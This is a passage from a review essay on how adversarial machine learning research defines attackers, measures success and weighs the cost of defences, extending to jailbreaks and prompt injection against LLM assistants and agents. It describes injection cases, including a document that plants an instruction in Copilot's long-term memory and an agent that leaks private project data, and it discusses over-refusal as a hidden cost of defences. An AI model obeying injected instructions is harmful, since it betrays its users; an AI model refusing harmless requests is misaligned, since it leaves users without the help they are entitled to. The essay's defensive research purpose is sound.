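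Two later audits examined other practices. *Insights on Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Machine Learning* (2025) reviews 53 studies of attacks on models that use tabular data, such as loan records. It checks whether the studies address eight practical concerns, including whether an attacker could make the change and whether the altered record would keep its meaning. The studies consistently prioritized attack success and covered the other concerns unevenly. This is the best evidence so far on the action space, though it is limited to tabular data.

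*Chasing Shadows* (2025) examines security research on language models for common flaws in method. Every paper had at least one, in full or in part, and the researchers discussed only 15.71% of the flaws in their own papers. None of them discussed failing to identify exactly which model they had used. These flaws differ from the ones in the 2018 critique, but the low rate of discussion suggests that authors seldom volunteer a weakness. They probably won't justify a loss of accuracy unless a reviewer asks them to.

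### From a preprint to a checklist

The 2018 critique remained a preprint, and Apruzzese and colleagues still described it as unpublished at the end of 2022. Some of its recommendations reached a wider audience through the 2019 checklist, but the checklist left out those on starting points and on justifying lost accuracy, so researchers who relied on it could easily miss them.

*Adversarial Machine Learning in Image Classification* (Machado, Silva and Goldschmidt, 2020), a survey for people who design defences, bases its guidance on the checklist and an earlier paper by Carlini and Wagner. It classifies threat models by six criteria, which are the attacker's influence on training, the attacker's knowledge, the kind of security violation, how specific the attack is, how much computation it takes, and its general approach. The six criteria don't include the attacker's starting point, which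 the survey's formal definition fixes in advance by making every adversarial image a legitimate image plus a perturbation.

The survey opens with biometric recognition and self-driving cars as motivation. A newcomer who learned the subject from it could easily take the standard rules as the definition of the problem rather than as one assumption about an attacker.

Some papers answer the checklist point by point. *Learning to Defense by Learning to Attack* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2020) does so in an appendix, to show that readers can trust its evaluation. The paper proposes a version of adversarial training in which a second neural network learns to produce the perturbations, replacing a fixed procedure such as projected gradient descent.

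The first item is to state a precise threat model. Jiang and colleagues replied that their model has no detector for adversarial examples, no component that cleans up images, no masked gradients and no information about how the attacks work. Their reply describes the defence, but doesn't identify an attacker or what one would want, know or be able to change.

Readers can infer part of the answer from the rest of the paper. Jiang and colleagues said they were defending against $l_\infty$ perturbations, and they tested against attackers who knew the model completely and attackers who had only a substitute. In the introduction, they warn that adversarial examples "undermine the security of deep learning" and mention autonomous driving and biometric authentication. But the introduction doesn't describe anyone attacking a car or a face scanner, so the paper doesn't connect its perturbation bound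 to its security motive.

The appendix is much better on experiments. Jiang and colleagues showed that their main attack grew stronger with more steps, that it succeeded every time once the bound was large enough, and that random search did worse. These checks address the faults that had made so many earlier defences fail.

For clean accuracy, the entry reads, "We reported." That satisfies the checklist, and the figures let readers go further. In one version with a small attacker network, the defended model scored 85.31% on clean CIFAR-10 images and 42.72% under the strongest of three attacks. Another version gave no protection against that attack and scored 94.41% on clean images. If it stands in for an undefended model, the break-even attack rate is

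$$\frac{94.41-85.31}{(94.41-85.31)+(42.72-0)} \approx 17.6\%$$

To meet the 2018 recommendation, the paper would have to name an application in which attackers send more than a sixth of the inputs, or in which successful attacks do far more harm than ordinary errors. The paper shows that an author can answer every checklist item conscientiously and still leave out the attacker, though a single paper can't show how often authors misread the checklist.

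### Attack papers and defence papers

What authors write also depends on what they expect reviewers to accept. Zhang (2026), in *AI Security Research Should Better Incentivize Defense Research*, argued that the rewards favour attack research. Zhang labelled each paper cited in 16 systematic reviews of AI security as an attack, a defence or neither. *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* (2024) gives an earlier, smaller count, covering papers on evasion (attacks on a finished model) at two security conferences. The table shows both counts alongside the survey of 88 papers.

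| Count | Papers covered | Attacks | Defences | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apruzzese and colleagues | Four security conferences, 2019–2021 | 64 | 24 | 2.67 to 1 |
| *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* | Evasion papers at two security conferences, 2023 | 21 | 4 | 5.25 to 1 |
| Zhang, security venues | Papers cited in 16 reviews | 189 | 90 | 2.10 to 1 |
| Zhang, AI venues | Papers cited in 16 reviews | 332 | 297 | 1.12 to 1 |
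| Zhang, all venues and preprints | Papers cited in 16 reviews | 644 | 518 | 1.24 to 1 |

The overall ratio of 1.24 depends heavily on which reviews were sampled. A review of black-box attacks cites 172 attack papers and 5 defences, while a review of mathematically proven robustness cites 19 attacks and 162 defences. If papers cited in several reviews are counted each time, the ratio for all 16 reviews is 1.40. It falls to 1.10 without the review of black-box attacks and rises to 1.92 without the review of proven robustness. Zhang acknowledged that a review's citations reflect how its writers see a field and don't measure everything the field produces.

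The imbalance at security conferences is better supported, since three counts made in different ways agree on its direction. Among AI conferences, the balance also varies with specialism. NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR, which cover machine learning in general, had slightly more defences than attacks in Zhang's sample, but the computer vision conference CVPR had more than four attacks for every defence. None of the counts includes rejected papers, so we can't tell from them whether reviewers reject defences or researchers write fewer of them.

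Zhang's main explanation is that reviewers judge the two kinds of paper by different standards. An attack has to work only once, perhaps on one version of one model, while reviewers expect a defence to hold up on several models against attackers who adapt to it, without slowing the system down or making it less accurate. Companies also tend to keep their defences private, so more defences probably exist than have been published.

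*Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* attributes some of the imbalance to the failures of early defences, which may have left reviewers too suspicious of new ones. It describes researchers who had tested their defence with an adaptive attack, asked the reviewers how to design a more effective one, and got no reply. The suspicion is understandable, given that 18 defences had failed by 2018, but researchers can't meet a reviewer's standard of evidence if the reviewer can't say what it is.

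Authors who expect reviewers to demand worst-case robustness have little reason to describe a weaker but more realistic attacker, so this demand works against the 2018 recommendations. Apruzzese and colleagues thought it unfair to reject a paper only because its attacker lacks perfect knowledge, if its authors show that the threat is likely.

One reviewer sensibly suggested that a paper can claim its defence withstands an attacker who can only send queries, but shouldn't rely on the attacker not knowing what the defender is doing.

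Zhang also considered the argument that attacks deserve priority. According to this argument, researchers need to understand how systems fail before they can protect them, and a premature defence may give false confidence. Attack papers can also show that a threat is smaller than people believed, as one review found for attempts to reconstruct private training data. Zhang replied that researchers had been studying attacks in some areas, including adversarial examples, for years. If the imbalance existed because the field was young, it should have shrunk as the field grew, but it widened between 2017 and 2022.

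That reply is convincing for small changes to images, where researchers would learn very little from another successful attack on an undefended network, but less so for new kinds of product, whose weaknesses nobody has explored yet. Zhang accepted that some areas may still need more attacks than defences.

Another objection is that too few defences are put to use. Many existing defences are too slow, too expensive or too hard to fit into a product, and another one tested only on a benchmark wouldn't change that. Zhang agreed that this may be true in some areas, but argued that private engineering gives other researchers nothing to examine or build on. A published defence of a real system would answer both concerns, but the survey of 88 papers found only one candidate.

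### What conferences now require

Zhang left open how to change the incentives. One option is for conferences to make a realistic attacker a condition of entry, and USENIX Security has moved in that direction. For its 2027 meeting, USENIX tells everyone who submits work on the security of machine learning to provide a threat model that covers four things:

1. The attackers the authors have in mind.
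2. The parts of the system that are exposed, which may include more than the learning algorithm.
3. How general the attack is.
4. How practical it is.

Papers on robustness must also present an adversary who deliberately tries to affect the system's performance. The organisers treat work that mainly improves a model's handling of noisy data as out of scope and reject it without a full review. This rule nearly enforces the 2018 critique's choice between describing a realistic attacker and presenting the work as something other than security. An entry like the one by Jiang and colleagues, which describes only the defence, wouldn't meet the rule.

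The rule doesn't mention starting points, although a strict reviewer could raise them under practicality. USENIX lists the effect of defences on performance among suitable research topics, but doesn't ask authors to argue that a loss is acceptable. The IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy set a more general requirement for 2026, that theoretical papers make "a convincing case" that their results matter in practice.

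Rules on sharing code are easier to enforce, because a reviewer can see at once whether the code is there. In the survey by Apruzzese and colleagues, the share of papers with public code rose from 25% in 2019 to 65% in 2021. USENIX introduced an open science policy for its 2025 meeting, and for 2027 it requires every submission to include an appendix explaining how to get the code and data, or why the authors can't provide them. It accepts a paper only on condition that the authors publish whatever they can make public.

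It is too early to tell whether the 2027 USENIX rules have improved threat models, because the first acceptances were due on 3 December 2026 and the final versions of those papers aren't due until January 2027. Even if every security venue had applied the rules, they would have covered only 90 (about 17%) of the 518 defence papers in Zhang's sample. Another 297 (about 57%) appeared at AI venues.

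## Applying the recommendations to language models

Gilmer and colleagues made their 2018 recommendations with classifiers in mind, but much of the research on attacks now concerns language models, which generate text in response to text. Companies offer these models as assistants that talk to users, and as agents that also act for users, for instance by reading email or making payments. Unlike a classifier, an assistant has no fixed list of labels, so authors must first decide what counts as an error.

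Jailbreaks and prompt injections differ in who carries them out. A jailbreaker is a user who wants something the developer trained the model to refuse, such as instructions for a bomb. A prompt injection comes from a third party, such as a stranger whose email makes an assistant forward its owner's files. *SoK: PIAtlas* (Damianakis and Psounis, 2026) instead defines a jailbreak by its goal, which is to get past the model's safety training. It defines an injection by its mechanism, in which untrusted text overrides the instructions of an application or a user, so a single attack can be both.

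### Who writes the input

Damianakis and Psounis write a model's input as

$$C = \langle s, u, d \rangle$$

where $s$ is the developer's standing instructions, $u$ is the user's message, and $d$ is everything the model reads along the way, such as web pages, emails and the output of tools. A jailbreaker writes all of $u$. If the developer has supplied no instructions, that is the whole input. A third-party injector writes only part of $d$, and has to wait for the user to request something that makes the model read it.

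Rando and colleagues explained why nobody has found a useful bound for jailbreaks. With images, the right answer depends on the input, so an attacker who turns a picture of a cat into a picture of a dog has achieved nothing, because the correct label has changed too. But a model should never explain how to build a bomb, however the user words the request, so there is no original input to stay close to. Jailbreaks are therefore closest to the unconstrained action space, and it is fairly clear that the attacker can start from any input.

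Papers on prompt injection also need to specify what the attacker knows about the user's task. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) distinguishes an attacker who knows the exact task, down to file names and addresses, from one who doesn't know what the user will request. Someone who plants text on a public web page usually doesn't know the request. An evaluation that assumes the attacker knows the exact task may therefore overstate the danger, unless the paper explains how the attacker could have learned it.

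*Self-Reflection Fine-Tuning* (2026) criticises earlier work for letting the attacker change an agent's surroundings at will, which overstates what a real attacker can do. Someone who can email an employee can't normally edit the employee's files. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) observes that disagreements about whether a defence works are often disagreements about the threat model. The attacker it considers controls at least one untrusted source and knows the defence, but can't alter the model or the software that enforces the rules.

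Reviews of jailbreaks have also become more explicit about the attacker. *SoK: Robustness in Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks* (2026) excludes attackers who can retrain the model or see its training data. But it still defines the attacker's goal very generally, as making the model break its safety policies and produce harmful content with little effort. Under the 2018 recommendations, a paper should also name a product and someone with a reason to attack it.

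### What counts as success

A tester can often check directly whether an injection worked, for example by seeing whether the agent sent the email the attacker wanted. But Chang, Nikolić and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Devil is in the Context* that the same sentence can be an attack or a legitimate request. If a document says "Send the completed report to the address below," the agent should send the report if the user told it to carry out the document's instructions, but not if the user wanted a summary.

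Chang and colleagues classify a prompt injection together with the user's task and the system's rules. They use nine properties with two values each, such as whether the source is trusted and whether the effect outlasts the session. The nine properties form 36 pairs, and each pair has four combinations of values, which makes 144 combinations in total. Nine benchmarks together left 19 of these untested. A benchmark's size was a poor guide to its coverage, since one with 208,095 attacks was built around only four scenarios.

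Jailbreaks are harder to score because "harmful" has no formal definition. Early studies counted any answer without a stock refusal phrase as a success, and most researchers now have another language model judge the answers. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) tried eight methods on three small models, using 50 harmful requests. By the refusal-phrase rule, the top-ranked method succeeded in 144 of 150 cases, or 96.0%. When a language model judged whether the answers were specific and convincing, the same method succeeded in only 4 cases, or 2.7%, and ranked last. The researchers read 50 of its answers and found that 31 merely repeated the request in English. They hadn't validated the stricter judge, so 2.7% may not be the true rate.

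A judge can also mislead without being wrong more often about one model than another. In an example from Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, two models are equally unsafe and a judge is right about 80% of the answers from each. Suppose each model gives 50 harmful answers and 50 harmless ones. The judge could reach 80% in either of these ways:

| | Harmful answers flagged | Harmless answers flagged | Reported success rate |
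|---|---|---|---|
| First model | 38 of 50 | 8 of 50 | 46% |
| Second model | 45 of 50 | 15 of 50 | 60% |

Chouldechova and colleagues also examined a published list of 160 requests that were supposed to break AI companies' rules. One was for tips on using adult dating apps. They found that, of the ten requests about political activities, one clearly broke OpenAI's policy, seven were borderline and two were harmless. A high success rate on such a list is therefore very weak evidence of danger.

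The number of attempts also matters. An earlier paper reported 89% success for its own method and 31% for a competing method, but it collected 392 answers per request with its own method and only one with the other. If each answer has an independent 1% chance of being harmful, the chance of at least one harmful answer in 392 is about 98%.

Chouldechova and colleagues want authors to state what behaviour counts as a success, what range of requests the test represents, and what resources and information the attacker has. This adapts the 2018 request for a definition to a model that can fail in many ways.

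### What a defence costs in usefulness

Rando and colleagues noted that a model that refuses every request is perfectly safe from jailbreaks but useless. For language models, the counterpart of lost clean accuracy is therefore lost usefulness, which means refusing harmless requests and, for agents, also failing to complete tasks.

The dating-app question shows how easily a test can confuse the two. A model that refuses to answer it gets a better safety score, even though it has only become less helpful. Even with good test requests, no single benchmark covers everything people do with an assistant, so authors can't report one figure as they would for an image classifier.

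Agents are easier to measure because their tasks have checkable results. *PIArena* (2026), which describes a platform for testing defences, makes good performance on clean inputs one of the defender's two objectives. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) requires a defended agent to finish ordinary tasks about as often as an undefended one. This paper also counts an agent as failing if it detects an injection but abandons the user's task.

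Chang and colleagues took 40 office tasks from an existing benchmark, each with an injection, and had a language model write a new variant of each. None of the original attacks succeeded, even without a defence, but 7 of the 40 variants succeeded against the undefended agent. Three of the defences reduced that number, but their drawbacks varied widely and could be large.

| Defence | How it works | Successful attacks | Tasks completed |
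|---|---|---|---|
| CaMeL | Separates planning from the reading of untrusted data, and checks the agent's actions against rules | 1 of 40 | 11 of 40 |
| DeBERTa detector | Uses a small classifier to look for injections | 3 of 40 | 16 of 40 |
| PromptArmor | Uses a language model to remove injected text before the agent reads it | 3 of 40 | 36 of 40 |

Compared with PromptArmor, CaMeL stopped two more attacks and left 25 more tasks unfinished. If attackers targeted every task, CaMeL would be the better choice only if a successful attack did more than 12.5 times as much harm as an unfinished task. If they targeted 1% of tasks, and both defences completed the other 99% at the rates in the table, a successful attack would have to do more than 1,250 times as much harm. A leak of a company's customer records might well do that much harm, but a wrong meeting time wouldn't. Chance could also explain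 the difference between one successful attack and three, but not the difference between 11 completed tasks and 36.

These results come from one inexpensive model and one kind of office work, so they don't establish which defence is best. But they show that a paper reporting only blocked attacks omits much of what a buyer needs to know.

### Real products and real attackers

Researchers who study prompt injection can easily name a real system. Damianakis and Psounis cite flaws that vendors have confirmed, including one that let attackers extract data from Microsoft 365 Copilot without the user clicking on anything, and one that let them run code through GitHub Copilot. The victim and the harm are clear in both cases.

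The injections people actually use are less dramatic. In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues (2026) searched 1.2 billion web addresses and two catalogues of internet-connected machines, and confirmed about 15,400 injections on 11,700 pages. In the web archive that supplied most of them, site operators had written 80.6% of the injections themselves. Many wanted to keep AI systems from using their content or to detect bots, and others were promoting something. The most common text was just an instruction to the model to return random numbers.

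Few of these injections would have worked. Khodayari and colleagues tested 13 models, and the highest compliance rate was 8%, for smaller models that received a page as plain text. When the input preserved the page's structure, the rate fell to between 0.2% and 1.1%.

This study has a limitation much like that of the phishing study by Apruzzese and colleagues. Khodayari and colleagues searched for 3,963 known phrases, so they would have missed a careful attacker who used new wording, and they couldn't search private email. Google also looked for known patterns in the sweep it describes in *AI threats in the wild* (2026). According to Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild*, Google saw malicious cases rise by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, but neither Google nor the security company Forcepoint found sophisticated, coordinated campaigns.

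It is less obvious who needs a jailbreak. Blue41, a group at the Belgian university KU Leuven, argues that malicious actors tend to choose the easiest method and that the focus on cleverly worded inputs may be misplaced. This is the same objection raised about stop signs. Someone who wants forbidden information may find it easier to use a model without working safeguards, perhaps one they have downloaded and modified. Developers have tried to build safeguards that survive such changes, but Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, found that evaluations can easily make them look more durable than they are. They advised researchers to limit their claims to narrow, well-defined threat models.

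The objection is weaker if the model under attack can do something that no freely available model can. A paper on jailbreaks should therefore state what the attacker gains over the easiest alternative. Governments may care about this too. In 2026, the software developer Simon Willison quoted a news report on talks between Anthropic and the US Commerce Department about the company's Fable model. The report named jailbreak-proof models as one option but added that perfect resistance may be impossible.

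### Harder to define, solve and evaluate

Rando and colleagues argued that security problems with language models are harder to define, solve and evaluate than robustness within an $l_p$ bound. Jailbreaks, one of their case studies, are hard to define because "harmful" has no formal meaning and there is no sensible limit on the input.

The problem is harder to solve for language models because researchers can't search for the worst case as they do with images. An image attack can follow the gradient in tiny steps, but text consists of separate units, so it can't be changed gradually. No formula expresses harm either, so researchers have to optimise a stand-in for it. In 2025, skilled people still found better attacks than programs did, so a tester couldn't estimate worst-case performance by running an algorithm. Defenders had a related problem because they relied mainly on known attacks to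 train more resistant models.

Language models are hard to evaluate consistently because companies update them without notice, often to block a newly published attack. Two research groups may therefore test different systems under the same name. Results can also mislead when a defence filters answers with the same judge that the tester uses to score them. The defence then gets a perfect score by construction, even if the judge misses many of the answers it should catch.

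Rando and colleagues considered the argument that researchers are finally working on the right problem, with attackers who can write whatever they like. The 2018 critique's authors had asked for much of this, and had conceded that measurement would be harder under realistic rules. Another argument is that jailbreaks are simpler than adversarial images, because a model only has to avoid certain answers, not decide whether a picture shows a cat. Rando and colleagues answered that the same knowledge can take so many forms that it is hard to show a model will never reveal it.

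Their argument is stronger for jailbreaks than for injections. They accepted that an injector's goal is often clear and measurable, though realistic test environments are expensive to build. Automated search has also become a more useful test. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026) uses language models to write the attacks. The most robust model resisted 87% of attacks when the attacker could make 150 queries, but only 66% at the largest query budget. Neither figure proves how the model would perform in the worst case, but other groups can try to beat a result with a stated budget, as they could with a result under an $l_p$ bound.

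### Which jailbreak papers are worth writing

In *Do not write that jailbreak paper*, an essay presented at ICLR 2025, Rando complained that jailbreak research had become a new ImageNet competition, with researchers chasing slightly higher success rates. Many papers exploited a model's known weakness 5% more often than before. Yet researchers who tested defences still used one of the early automated attacks and ignored its marginally better successors.

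An earlier version of the essay draws a comparison with buffer overflows, in which a program writes data past the end of the memory reserved for it. After a famous article showed how to exploit them, the influential work introduced new kinds of exploit or ways to prevent them, and researchers didn't write hundreds of papers on minor variants.

The version in ICLR Blogposts sets out what a jailbreak paper at a main conference should do:

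1. It should expose a weakness in a model or defence that someone claims is robust, using requests that break the policy in force.
2. It should not offer another version of a known attack, or a small change that gets around a patch.
3. It should explore new threat models in new products or with new kinds of input.

The first condition would have excluded the question about dating apps. The rest of the test is mainly about novelty, so a paper could pass without identifying anyone who would use the jailbreak.

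Rando also published some replies to the essay. One was that researchers are poor judges of their own work's importance, so reviewers should help. Rando agreed, but thought such essays could still encourage reflection. Others said that even incremental papers bring people into the field and build shared knowledge. Rando largely accepted this, but preferred that these people work on problems where an extra researcher would make more difference. Others saw real progress in the growing robustness of products. Rando replied that most of this robustness came from complex, closed systems with many components, which protect users but make it harder to tell whether anyone has solved the underlying problem.

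Attacks that fail this test can still be worth publishing. Researchers may learn nothing new from an attack that gets around last month's patch, but the vendor learns that the patch didn't work and that customers are still exposed. Gavish (2026), of Google's security team, writes in *Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections* that injection isn't the kind of problem "you 'solve' and move on" from. A company in that position needs people to keep testing its products. Rando and colleagues themselves considered attacks on ill-defined problems valuable when the potential harm is clear and immediate. Chouldechova and colleagues exempted demonstrations from their criticism because one real failure proves that failure is possible, whatever the success rate.

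A single attack can also reveal a weakness that a success rate would not show. In one case that Chang and colleagues analysed, a document about Albert Einstein led Microsoft 365 Copilot to save a malicious instruction in its long-term memory, where it affected later conversations. A defence that restricts what untrusted text can do may not stop this, because the system can later treat the saved instruction as trusted text. In another case, an agent working on a reported software fault also published information from the user's private projects. A test that checked only whether the agent had completed its task would have missed the leak.

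Vendors can fix their own products after such a disclosure, but other companies need to know whether their defences cover the same kind of attack. Chang and colleagues therefore want researchers who propose a defence to list which kinds of injection they tested, which they claim to stop and which they leave out. The operator of an email assistant with a long-term memory could then see whether anyone had tested the defence against an attack like the one on Copilot.
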